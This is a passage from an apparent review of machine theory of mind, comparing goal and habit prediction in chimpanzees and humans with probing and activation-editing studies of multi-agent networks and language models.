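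Most of these studies concern seeing and knowing, but *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes one about goals. A person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees normally hurried to that bucket ahead of the person. They stayed where they were for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, or if someone had thrown a clipboard that landed there. The person moved the same way in both cases, so the chimpanzees seem to have considered the person's likely goal. A general-purpose explanation is possible here too, since a sudden noise or a flying clipboard could make a chimpanzee hesitate whatever it expects the person to do. Playing the same noise when the person has no reason to respond to it would help to separate the two explanations.

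### People predict from goals and from habits

According to Andrews (2005), Povinelli and Vonk think that humans, like chimpanzees, predict what others will do from behavioural abstractions and not by reasoning about beliefs and desires. Experiments with adults suggest that people do both, depending on the situation.

It makes sense to use both goals and habits to predict behavior, because people and animals sometimes plan and sometimes act from habit. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. An observer who predicted every rat's behavior from its goal would be wrong about the extensively trained rats.

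Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people allow for habit when they predict what someone will do. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. Then a shorter route opened. After two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86% did. Most people therefore still expected the person to plan, even after more repetition. They may have expected this too often. In an earlier study of a virtual maze, most participants who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later.

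The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the small effect. Someone who takes the same route eight times may do so out of habit or because of an additional preference for that route, and the record fits both. In a version that mentioned habits, people thought the old route more likely the longer the person had been using it, up to a probability of about one half. The number of days made no significant difference in a version that did not mention habits.

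People were much more willing to predict habits in a story about a door. A man starting a new job learns that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants rated which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case people leaned towards the wrong turn although he had been warned. When he had the anticlockwise habit, the average fell to 33 if he was in a hurry and rose to 64 if he hesitated first. Describing him as preoccupied also moved predictions towards the habit. Habits do gain more control over people's actions under similar conditions.

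A test that counts the goal-based answer as correct in conflict cases assumes that the actor plans. If the actor has a strong habit, an observer that models the actor well should predict the habitual action, even if the observer represents the actor's goal perfectly.

People face a related choice when they learn from others. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) had two groups of 30 people watch a player choose among three slot machines. Each machine paid out green, blue or red tokens with probabilities that everyone could see. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and only the player knew which. On a third of the trials, the observers had to choose a machine themselves. They could copy the player's most frequent recent choice, or work out which colour was valuable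 and pick the machine most likely to pay out that colour.

One machine was unavailable on each trial, which helped separate these strategies. Suppose machines A, B and C give green tokens with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and green is the valuable colour. The player chooses A over C once and then, with A unavailable, chooses B over C twice. The observer then chooses between A and B. An observer who copies recent choices takes B, while one who has inferred the goal takes A.

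The observers' choices showed both influences. The researchers fitted models to some participants and used them to predict the choices of others. The table shows the percentage each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with goal inference only | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Best model with copying only | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| Best planned model that shifts between the two | 76.5 | 74.9 |

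Two conditions affected the balance between goal inference and copying. Frequent changes in the valuable colour favoured goal inference, because they made the player's past choices a poor guide. Less distinct machines, with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, favoured copying, because it was harder to work out which machine was best. In the first group, the model's average weight on goal inference was 0.60 when the colour changed often and the machines were distinct, and 0.47 when the colour was stable and the machines were less distinct. In the second group, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43.

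The shifting model gives more weight to goal inference when that strategy's predictions are more reliable. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), the published version, reports that activity in several brain regions reflected this reliability, including the temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about other minds. However, the task required people to make their own choices rather than predict the player's. Copying worked only because the observer and the player wanted the same tokens.

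### What carries over to networks

The sceptics' argument applies unchanged to networks. A network's predictions are a function of its inputs, so the rule h exists for any network, and no set of predictions can prove that the network has a goal variable. But researchers want to know how a network computes h, and in particular whether it first computes something like m. To find out, they can use methods that are unavailable to researchers who study apes.

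One advantage of studying a network is that researchers know its history. A sceptic can always suggest that a chimpanzee learned a rule before the experiment or was born with it. A small observer network starts with random weights, and researchers can search its training episodes for anything that would teach the rule. For example, one version of ToMnet coped with swaps out of an actor's sight without having trained on any. Researchers can also leave out one type of episode and train the network again, but they can't raise the same chimpanzee again without a particular experience. Searching the training data is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet. A network's design can also favour some rules over others before training begins.

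Researchers can also freeze a network's weights during a test. This prevents the kind of learning that probably helped the chimpanzees with the man who had a bag over his head, though a network with memory can still adapt within an episode.

The goggles test could work for players, though not for an observer like ToMnet, which has no view of its own for a barrier to block. Researchers could train two copies of a player with tiles that look the same from a distance but that only one copy can see through. No co-player would stand behind these tiles during training. If the two copies then made different predictions about a co-player behind a tile, the difference would have to come from their own experience. A player that interprets others by running its own policy from their position, as in Self Other-Modeling, would be a natural candidate. The line-of-sight explanation would still be possible,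 but researchers could look inside the network for what it had stored about the tile and about the co-player.

Researchers can also test Whiten's count of links directly in a network. If the network has twelve separate links, changing the link between one cue and one response should leave the other responses unchanged. If the cues all affect the responses through a single variable, changing that variable from "knows" to "doesn't know" should alter all three responses, whichever cue had set it.

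## Reading others' goals from a network's hidden states

Researchers can record the activity of a player's hidden layers and search it for information about the co-players. If the network stores a co-player's goal in a simple form, a probe should be able to recover it. Most such studies examine players rather than observer networks, because a player learns only from reward, with no explicit training to represent others.

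### How to train and score a linear probe

Researchers start with a trained network and fix its weights. They let it play and record the activity h of one layer, together with the fact they hope to find there. Suppose the layer has 128 units and the fact is which of three landmarks a co-player will end up at. A linear probe computes a score for each landmark,

z = Wᵀh + b,

where W holds 128 × 3 weights and b adds a constant to each score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

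p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of −ln p_y, where y is the correct landmark. Here −ln p_y is 0.41 if the first landmark is correct and 2.41 if the third is. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses the same kind of loss to read the board state from a network that predicts Othello moves.

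The researchers then test the probe on episodes it was not trained on. They usually use a linear probe, because a more flexible classifier might compute the goal itself from raw input that the layer merely passes on.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. One baseline always gives the most common answer, and another is a probe of the same type trained on the network's raw input. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which looks for signs of failure inside a language model working on tasks, adds two controls, one with random noise as input and one with shuffled labels. It also puts all attempts at a task in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising the task.

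### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, applied this method to a game in which three agents have to cover three landmarks on a plane. The reward rises as each landmark's nearest agent gets closer to it, and falls with every collision. Each agent should therefore take a different landmark, but nobody assigns them.

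At each step an agent receives 14 numbers: two for its velocity, two for its position, and ten for the relative positions of the landmarks (six) and the other agents (four). The agent's network passes these through two hidden layers of 128 units each and outputs five numbers that control the agent's acceleration. The agents have no memory, so each action depends only on the current 14 numbers.

The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, a standard method, then recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For each time step, they trained separate probes to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the end of the episode. They trained the probes on three quarters of the recorded episodes and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the 14 input numbers and on the network's output.

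The probes predicted another agent's final landmark from the first hidden layer with 50–70% accuracy, against 33% for random guessing. Accuracy was above chance at the first time step and rose during the episode. It was lower when the probes used the second hidden layer or the raw observations, and about 33% when they used the output. The researchers suggest that the second layer mainly represents the agent's own next action and loses some information about others. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar drop in a transformer trained on unlabelled recordings of goal-directed behaviour. Probes could read the actor's current subgoal deep in that network, but after long training they did worse close to the output.

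The journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports a higher range for the first layer, 55–80%. It uses four-fold cross-validation, in which every episode serves as test data once, and excludes episodes in which another agent did not end on exactly one landmark. Matiisen and colleagues (2022) told a reviewer that cross-validation only made the curves smoother, so excluding the unclear episodes may account for some of the rise. The journal version also corrects the claim that the network's output contains no information about the others' landmarks. Scores from the output and the observations were close to 33%, but not exactly 33%, because the agents still slightly preferred certain landmarks.

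The same reviewer asked for statistical tests, and the researchers compared the scores with 33%. Nearly all the scores were significantly higher. However, with thousands of episodes, even a score of 36% would pass the test, so the result depends on whether 33% is the right baseline.

### Simple ways to guess another agent's landmark

Several simple rules do better than 33% without any information about another agent's goal.

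| Rule | Information it needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | None | 33% |
| Always name that agent's favourite | Which agent it is | 74%, 75% or 99%, depending on the agent |
| Name a landmark other than one's own target | One's own target | 50% if the agents always divide the landmarks |
| Name the landmark nearest to that agent, at the last step | Current positions | Nearly 100% |

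The agents' favourite landmarks come from ordinary training, in which each agent always occupies the same place in the others' observations. In one such run, the three agents covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. In those episodes, the first agent took landmark 1 74% of the time, the second took landmark 2 75% of the time and the third took landmark 3 99% of the time. A probe with all its weights set to zero can predict the third agent's landmark almost perfectly from the constant b alone, even if its input is random noise. For this reason, Matiisen and colleagues took their main results from agents trained with their order in the observations shuffled at random each episode.

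Shuffling does not remove the information in an agent's own target. A layer that guides the agent towards landmark 1 must carry some information about landmark 1, and the probes read an agent's own final landmark more accurately than any other agent's. If the agents always divide the landmarks, any other agent must be going to landmark 2 or 3, and a guess between the two is right 50% of the time. In practice the division sometimes fails. If another agent ends up at a different landmark with probability q, the guess is right with probability q/2, or 45% for q = 0.9. The bottom of the 2018 range is therefore about what one would expect from a network that represents only its own plan.

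Agents' current positions could explain even the scores of 70% or 80%. The journal version notes that at the first step, an agent is likely to go to the landmark closest to it. By the last step, a successful agent is already at its landmark, so the supposed intention is just its current location.

The network's input contains all these positions, yet a linear probe of the input does badly because it cannot compare them. Suppose an agent and a landmark can each be at −1 or +1 on a line. They are together when the two numbers have the same sign, and no weighted sum gets all four combinations right. Two hidden units of the type these networks use can compute the distance between an agent at x and a landmark at m:

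|x − m| = max(0, x − m) + max(0, m − x).

A hidden layer can thus make the nearest landmark easier to decode than it is from the raw input, even if training never favoured information about other agents' goals. A layer with random weights might also make it somewhat easier. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much, but neither version of the study reports that control.

The input also limits what the probes could have found. It includes the other agents' positions but not their speeds or past moves. If two partners with different targets stood in the same spot, a shuffled agent would receive the same 14 numbers and have the same hidden-layer activity, so a probe would have to make the same prediction for both. The probe can therefore only detect a behavioural regularity, namely where an agent in that position usually ends up, and not a goal variable that tracks what a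 particular partner pursues.

The journal version gives another reason why the scores stay below 100%. An agent only needs to work out whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner is going where. A probe for whether the agent's own landmark will be free would be closer to what the task requires.

The reviewer also objected to calling a landmark an intention. The researchers kept the word "intention" and defined it as a plan to cover a specific landmark, but they labeled each agent with the landmark it ended up covering. An agent that heads for landmark 2, finds it occupied and covers landmark 1 instead is labeled 1, even though for most of the episode it planned to cover landmark 2.

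### Partners that always go to the same landmark

Matiisen and colleagues also tested how well the agents adapt to unfamiliar partners. They put one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes straight to its own fixed landmark, so the trained agent has to cover the remaining one. The table shows how often the group covered all three landmarks in the run described above, where agents trained together succeeded 48% of the time.

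| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Second | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Third | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The group did better than usual when the free landmark was an agent's favourite, because the fixed partners never failed, but success fell to 2 or 3% when it was the agent's least favourite. The agent had all the information it needed, since it could see both partners go directly to their landmarks.

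These agents relied on a fixed division of the landmarks, which also made their partners' landmarks so easy to predict. The agents with the highest probe scores in the study could therefore hardly adapt at all. If their hidden layers had contained a general variable for a partner's target, and their policies had used it, they would have gone to the free landmark. Perhaps the layers still encoded where the fixed partners were going, but the policies did not use this information. The researchers could have tested this by applying the probes to episodes with fixed partners.

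The shuffled agents, which provided the 50–70% figure, did not fail in this way. The journal version compares four training methods over five runs:

| Training | Success with agents trained together | Success with fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Several policies for each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |

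Shuffled agents did almost as well with fixed partners as with each other. They must therefore respond to where their partners are, which fits the probe results. But they could do this without representing their partners' goals, for example by following the rule "go to a landmark that nobody else is close to."

### A probe test that separates goals from habits

A better test would use actors whose goals, usual places and next actions do not always go together. In the earlier example of the actor with the ball and the toy bear, a network would first watch the actor's past episodes. Researchers would then train three probes on the same hidden activity in the network, one for the actor's goal (ball or bear), one for its usual place (left or right) and one for its next action. They should take the goal label from how they built the actor, or from its choices when both toys are equally easy to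 reach.

Suppose there are 1,000 test episodes, all with the ball on the left and the bear on the right. In 900 of them, the actor's favourite toy is on the side where the actor usually went. In the other 100, the conflict cases, the favourite has switched sides, so a ball-seeker that has always gone right should now go left. If the network stores only the actor's usual side, a "goal" probe can map "left" to "ball" and "right" to "bear". It will be correct in all 900 ordinary episodes and wrong in all 100 conflict cases, for an overall accuracy of 90%.

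An overall score can hide this failure. A probe with 95% accuracy might be right in every ordinary episode but in only half of the conflict cases, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Boards on which an actor's goal conflicts with its usual place cannot rule out that a goal probe is detecting the actor's next action instead. If the actors pursue their goals, a ball-seeker steps left next in all 1,000 episodes, so "about to step left" predicts the goal perfectly. Researchers also need boards on which both toys are behind the same door and every actor takes the same first step. The table gives the expected accuracy of a goal probe, assuming that goal and usual place are unrelated among the actors on the boards with a door.

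| What the network stores | All 1,000 episodes | 900 ordinary episodes | 100 conflict cases | Both toys behind one door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Usual place | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Next action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| None of these | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The past layouts of the toys have to differ from one actor to another, because a probe reads what the network has stored about the actor. Swapping the toys just before the test, as in the infant experiments, would not distinguish a code for the actor's goal from a code for the side it usually went to. If every actor had previously seen the ball on the left, the actors that usually went left would be exactly the ball-seekers, so a code for "left" would match the label "ball" for every actor, wherever the toys are now.

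Goal, usual place and next action should vary independently in the probe's training data. Otherwise, the probe may learn to read the usual place or next action instead of the goal.

A linear probe also makes researchers less likely to credit the network with an inference that the probe made. A network might store "this actor went left" and "the ball was on the left" as separate facts without combining them into "this actor wants the ball". Inferring the goal from those facts requires checking whether the two sides match, just as one would compare an agent's position with a landmark's. From these two facts alone, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four left-right combinations correctly, while a flexible classifier would get all four right.

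The probe should be tested on new actors. A layer with 128 units can store something distinctive about each familiar actor, and a linear probe on that layer can divide up to 129 points into two groups in any way, unless the points are arranged in a special pattern. With 40 familiar actors, the probe could therefore learn even random labels, but it would fail on actors it had not trained on. Training a probe on random labels and testing it on the same actors would show how much of a score could come from recognising individuals.

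One hundred conflict cases are barely enough. A probe that performs at chance will score between about 40% and 60% on them 19 times out of 20, so 400 would be safer.

A network with a low score may still represent the goal, but in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The level of detail in the network's input can also affect what probes recover. Ehrlich and colleagues used probes to recover separate beliefs about interacting automata, and found that a coarser record of the automata's behaviour could disrupt that separation.

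### Probes of players in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use better controls than the 2018 experiment, but most test for representations of something other than a goal. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used the cooking game Overcooked. Each agent had a memory and played with partners that differed in how long they had to wait between actions when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, but it was not told the partner's speeds or rewarded for inferring them.

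The researchers tested agents with 46 partners in five kitchens and trained linear probes to read each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent interacted with its partner. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, less accurate for agents that had trained with a single partner, and least accurate for agents that had trained with many partners but had no control over the jobs. Training with varied partners was therefore not enough to make the agents store much about them, and the agents stored more when the information could improve their own decisions.

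A partner's speed is an ability, and one can estimate it by counting the steps between the partner's moves. The agent's own decisions may also reveal it. An agent that keeps telling its partner to serve soup probably has a partner that serves quickly, so a probe might be reading the agent's plan, as with the landmarks. The researchers split the data by random seed, using 16 of each partner's 20 runs for training and four for testing. The same partners therefore appeared in both sets, and recognising them would have helped the probe.

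In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a probe to identify an opponent's cards from the hidden states of a network that had learned Indian rummy. In this game, each player holds 13 cards and can take either an unseen card or the top card of an open pile. Mohan recorded 6,000 games and kept all the positions from each game on the same side of the train-test split. The baseline was card counting, which treats every card not visible elsewhere as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand.

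The 13 cards that the probe rated most likely included an average of 47.2% of the opponent's hand (6.1 cards), compared with 37.3% (4.8 cards) for card counting. Mohan concludes that the network had learned to use the opponent's past choices. But everyone sees when an opponent takes a card from the open pile, and the network's input includes a record of these cards, which card counting does not use. Remembering one or two of them could explain the whole gain. A probe of the raw input would have tested this.

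In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict where a nearby car would be one to four seconds later. They studied driving networks trained on recorded traffic or by reinforcement learning in simulation. Probes of the hidden layers predicted better than probes of the raw input. For the networks trained to imitate human drivers, most of this gain came from cars that were driving straight or fitted none of the paper's movement categories. The gain was much smaller for cars that were turning or reversing.

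The researchers also examined the moments before collisions separately. The imitating network's signal for the area around its own car became clearly stronger only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The network trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, although there were few collisions to analyse. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a good average score is weak evidence of performance in the rare situations where another driver does something unusual. A future position is not a goal either, but a conflict-case test requires the same separate scoring of rare cases.

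*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes that read an agent's own plans in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* applies the idea to a partner's goal. Two agents start at the bottom of a small grid, and each has a private goal at the end of one of three corridors. A probe was used to predict one agent's corridor from the other agent's memory. Its F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.344 at the start, about the same as guessing, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

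This label is a real goal, because the environment assigns it before the partner moves. But on such a small board, a partner may be at or near its corridor after five steps, and the post does not compare the probe with one given only the partner's position. The post notes that both agents used the same network, so the decoded information might result from the shared weights. One could separate the goal from the path by blocking a corridor so that a partner with a goal on the left has to enter through the centre.

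Only one of these studies compares opponents that differ in what they want with opponents that differ in how they act. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which both players choose A or B. The opponent was one of two types, and the study tested whether a probe could identify the type from the model's hidden activity. In one version, the prompt gave each type's probability of choosing A. In another, it gave each type's payoffs, so the model had to infer how a player with those payoffs would act.

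For the larger models, probes identified the opponent's type with more than 75% accuracy when the types differed in their action probabilities. When the types differed in their payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. The second task is harder, partly because it involves calculating the best strategy for each set of payoffs before comparing it with the opponent's moves. A separate test shows why a raw-input baseline is useful. A linear probe of the game record did nearly as well as a probe of the hidden activity at estimating how often the opponent chose A, which takes little more than a tally, but it did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type.

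The larger models nevertheless chose the best reply most often in the version with payoffs, where the opponent's type was hardest to read. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and their own payoffs, without first identifying the type. That would have worked well here, because each opponent used the same strategy throughout, and its payoffs and past moves never predicted different behavior. The researchers could create a conflict case by announcing new payoffs for the opponent halfway through, such as the bonus for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The output of a probe for what the opponent wants should then change before the next move, while the output of a probe for how often the opponent has chosen A should not.

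## Editing goals and beliefs inside a predictor

Editing a network's internal activity can show whether it uses its information about an actor's goal, which probes cannot show. Suppose part of that activity seems to represent "ball", and a researcher changes it to its value for "bear". If that part is a goal variable, the network should now predict that the actor will walk to the bear on every board, even when this requires a detour. If it is a stored habit such as "go left", the edit should change the predicted move in the same way wherever the toys are.

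### The same edit on three boards

On board A, the ball is three cells to the actor's left and the bear is three cells to its right. Board B swaps the toys. Board C is board A with a wall directly to the actor's right, which the actor can get around by stepping up first. The table shows what three kinds of predictor should predict after an edit.

| What the researcher edits | Board A | Board B | Board C |
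|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: "left" becomes "right" | Right, to the bear | Right, to the ball | Right, into the wall |
| Rule: "step towards the ball" becomes "step towards the bear" | Right, to the bear | Left, to the bear | Right, into the wall |
| Goal variable: "ball" becomes "bear" | Right, to the bear | Left, to the bear | Up, then round the wall to the bear |

An experiment on board A alone can't distinguish the three edits, because they all have the same effect there. Researchers can identify the habit on board B and the rule on board C. But a predictor with two complete tables of moves, one for ball-seekers and one for bear-seekers, could still pass on all three boards if the edit switched it from one table to the other. Researchers therefore also need to test it on boards left out of training, for which the tables have no entries.

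One way to make the edit is to record the network's activity h for many ball-seekers and many bear-seekers, then add the difference between the two averages:

h′ = h + (h̄_bear − h̄_ball).

This works only if the two groups have different goals but are otherwise alike. If most of the recorded bear-seekers also tended to go right, the difference would contain "right" as well as "bear", and the edit would change that habit along with the goal.

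Another way to edit a predictor is activation patching, which copies activity recorded in one situation into another. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also describes a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which checks whether behaviour stays the same when an intervention leaves the supposed variable unchanged. For example, copying the supposed goal variable from one ball-seeker to another should not change the predictions, even if the two agents have different habits.

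We can score an edit by comparing the network's edited prediction with its prediction for a real bear-seeker in the same position. Suppose that on board C the network gives "up" a probability of 0.02 before the edit and 0.80 after it, and gives it 0.95 for a real bear-seeker. The edit has closed (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or 84%, of the gap. A random edit of the same size should close almost none of it.

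### A network with labelled beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering and colleagues built a predictor whose beliefs and desires are easy to edit. It observes simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. All the places are open, so a pedestrian's only possible mistake is to believe that one is closed. For each walk, the simulator chooses a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a place in that category that the pedestrian believes is open. The pedestrian takes a nearly shortest path there.

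The network receives ten of the walker's other walks, five recent ones, and the current walk up to some point. It estimates the walker's preferences from the ten walks, and its beliefs from the ten and the five together. The idea is that a walker who often visited a place but has lately stopped may think it is closed. During training, the network receives the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations as labels. The goal predictor G then computes

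p̂(destination) = G(π̂, b̂, z),

where π̂ lists the estimated preference for each place, b̂ lists the estimated probability that the walker believes each place is open, and z summarises the current walk. Information from the other walks can reach G only through π̂ and b̂, which form a bottleneck. To ask what a walker with different beliefs would do, one changes the numbers in b̂ and runs G again.

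The most important baseline uses the same inputs and labels, but its goal predictor receives the network's raw summaries of the other walks instead of π̂ and b̂. Comparing this baseline with the bottleneck model separates the effect of the bottleneck from that of the labels. Doering and colleagues also tested a network that sees only the current walk, one that sees all the walks but has no belief or desire labels, and a simple count of past visits. Inverse planning served as an approximate upper limit. The table gives the percentage of destinations predicted correctly.

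| Walkers and belief patterns | Matched baseline, half the walk | Bottleneck, half the walk | Inverse planning, half the walk | Matched baseline, whole walk | Bottleneck, whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar walkers, familiar beliefs | 31.5 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 55.6 |
| New walkers, familiar beliefs | 27.5 | 36.1 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| Familiar walkers, unseen beliefs | 28.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 43.6 | 51.9 |
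| New walkers, unseen beliefs | 28.8 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 55.9 |

By the end of the walk, the walker is standing at its destination, and inverse planning identifies that destination correctly about 94% of the time. The networks still get nearly half the destinations wrong because they average over every step, which reduces the weight of the last position.

The bottleneck's lead of 51.9% to 43.6% on unseen belief patterns is weak evidence that an explicit belief channel helps with new beliefs, because the lead is almost as large for familiar walkers with familiar beliefs and largest for new walkers with familiar beliefs. It is more likely that the matched baseline learned to recognise the 15 training walkers from its raw summaries, which did not help with new ones. The lead is also unstable. In a separate comparison with five random seeds, the matched baseline averaged 25.3% on familiar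 walkers and the bottleneck 19.6%. Doering and colleagues claim only that the bottleneck stays competitive and offers editable channels.

### What the edits did

The researchers edited a desire by replacing π̂ with a typical profile for another category, such as food for a walker on its way to a class, while keeping the beliefs and path the same. Halfway through the walk, a profile that put all its weight on one category raised that category's total probability by an average of 0.34 for familiar walkers. A softer profile, averaged from the network's own estimates, raised it by about 0.15. The effect was significant for at least 27 of the 30 pairs of original and substituted categories.

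These are large effects in the right direction, but the test resembles board A. The places never move, no streets are blocked, and the network predicts a destination instead of the next step. Since π̂ and the output are both lists of the same 24 places, a goal predictor that mostly copied π̂ to the output would pass. To reproduce boards B and C, the researchers would have to rearrange the map and have the network predict the route.

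Belief edits had much less effect. The researchers marked the walker's actual destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open. Halfway through the walk, the destination's probability fell by 0.015 for familiar walkers and 0.024 for new ones, while the three alternatives together gained about 0.006. In the simulation, a walker never goes to a place it believes is closed, so the correct probability after the edit is zero. The fall was far too small, even though the network gave the true destination a probability of only about 0.08 halfway through the walk in a related test.

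The effect was not entirely consistent, even in direction. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each walker, so that repeated walks did not count as independent evidence, the fall remained clear for new walkers (p = 0.0006) but not for familiar ones (p = 0.052). In another test with the same kind of edit, the probability of the original destination rose by 0.001 to 0.002.

That other test also compared the edited network with the simulator. The researchers gave the simulated walker the same new beliefs or desires and reran the simulator to get a new destination. The network's top prediction matched this destination in 6–22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data. The destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33–47% of cases, compared with 21% for random guessing among 24 places.

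One reason for the weak belief edits is that the network was poor at estimating beliefs. Its overall accuracy was 76%, whereas answering "open" every time would be right about 86% of the time. Its F1 score for places the walker believed closed was 39% on the test walks. Answering "closed" every time would score 24%, given by 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of places that are closed. The network's F1 score on validation data also fell during training, from a peak of 40% to 33%, as training traded some accuracy about beliefs for better predictions of destinations. The numbers in b̂ may therefore also carry useful information that their labels don't describe.

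### Predicting just as well without beliefs

Doering and colleagues also trained versions of the network that each lacked one channel. Without the desire channel, accuracy fell substantially, especially early in the walk. Without the belief channel, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for both familiar and new walkers, and at some points in the walk it was slightly higher.

So the network could predict these walkers as well without a belief variable as with one, even though false beliefs affected where they went. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a predictor represents beliefs. A network free to form its own internal variables would also have gained little from forming one for beliefs.

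False beliefs seldom changed where walkers went in these data. Across the eight belief patterns used in training, walkers believed that 26 of 192 places were closed, or 13.5%. If they liked all places equally, a false belief would change their destination in only 13.5% of walks. If a predictor with perfect knowledge of the beliefs got 40% of those walks right and one without it got none right, the overall difference would be 0.135 × 0.4, or 5.4 percentage points. The belief channel was far from perfect, so a gain of less than one point is not surprising.

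Beliefs also matter less as the walk goes on, because they affect the path only through the destination. A walker who thinks the nearest library is closed heads for another one, and an observer can follow the path without knowing why the walker took it. In the study by Bianco and colleagues, learning to predict beliefs helped most when the actor could not yet see its target.

Doering and colleagues tried training with more false beliefs, so that walkers believed about 30% of places were closed. The F1 score rose from 39% to 52%, which they take as evidence that the original data had too few examples. But the score for always answering "closed" rose even more, from 24% to 46%, so the network may not have become better at reading beliefs. The edits did work better. Marking the destination as closed now lowered its probability by about 0.01 in the test where it had previously risen. Setting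 all beliefs to "open" also changed the predictions about twice as much as before, though there were about twice as many "closed" beliefs to change.

A more direct test would score the network with and without its belief channel, using only walks where a false belief changed the destination. An average over all walks hides these conflict cases for beliefs.

The larger limitation is that the researchers built and labelled the channels themselves. Doering and colleagues say they do not claim that a network could identify these variables without supervision. Their study shows what editing a predictor's beliefs and desires would look like, but it does not show that a network like ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained without such a bottleneck, would form anything similar.

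### Labelled concepts for human players

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, used labels in a predictor of human behaviour. They had recordings of 75 missions in which people searched a damaged building in Minecraft for 34 injured victims. Treating one of the ten critically injured victims took 15 seconds and earned 30 points, while treating any other victim took half as long and earned 10. One beep near a room meant it held an ordinary victim and two beeps meant a critical one, but some participants did not know this.

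The system has separate parts for beliefs, intentions and actions. Fixed rules keep track of what the player has seen, a neural network predicts the next room or victim the player will go to, and a standard route-finding algorithm works out the actions. The researchers modified one layer of the neural network with concept whitening, which removes correlations between the layer's activations, then rotates them so that each labelled concept lines up with its own axis.

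Of the ten concepts, four were stages of the mission, three described what the player had been told, and three recorded whether a door, an ordinary victim or a critical victim was in view. The table shows how often the network predicted the player's next target correctly.

| Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 73.0% |
| All ten concepts | 84.0% |
| Without the concepts for what the player knew | 69.2% |
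| Without those and the mission stages | 41.2% |

Labels helped only when the concepts were well chosen. The network did far worse with just the three concepts for what was in view than with no concepts. When Oguntola and colleagues started from the weights of the ordinary network, accuracy dropped less, but still fell to 54.9%. Forcing a layer to represent poorly chosen concepts can evidently displace information that it needs.

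Most of these concepts describe a player's circumstances. Only those for what the player knew come close to mental states, and they record which instructions the player received. Using the ten activations, a decision tree classified the network's prediction as an ordinary victim, a critical victim or an opening with 93% accuracy, but this is only a correlation. The researchers left editing the concepts to future work. An obvious experiment would be to change "does not know what the beeps mean" to "knows" and see whether the network then predicts that the player will enter a room after two beeps.

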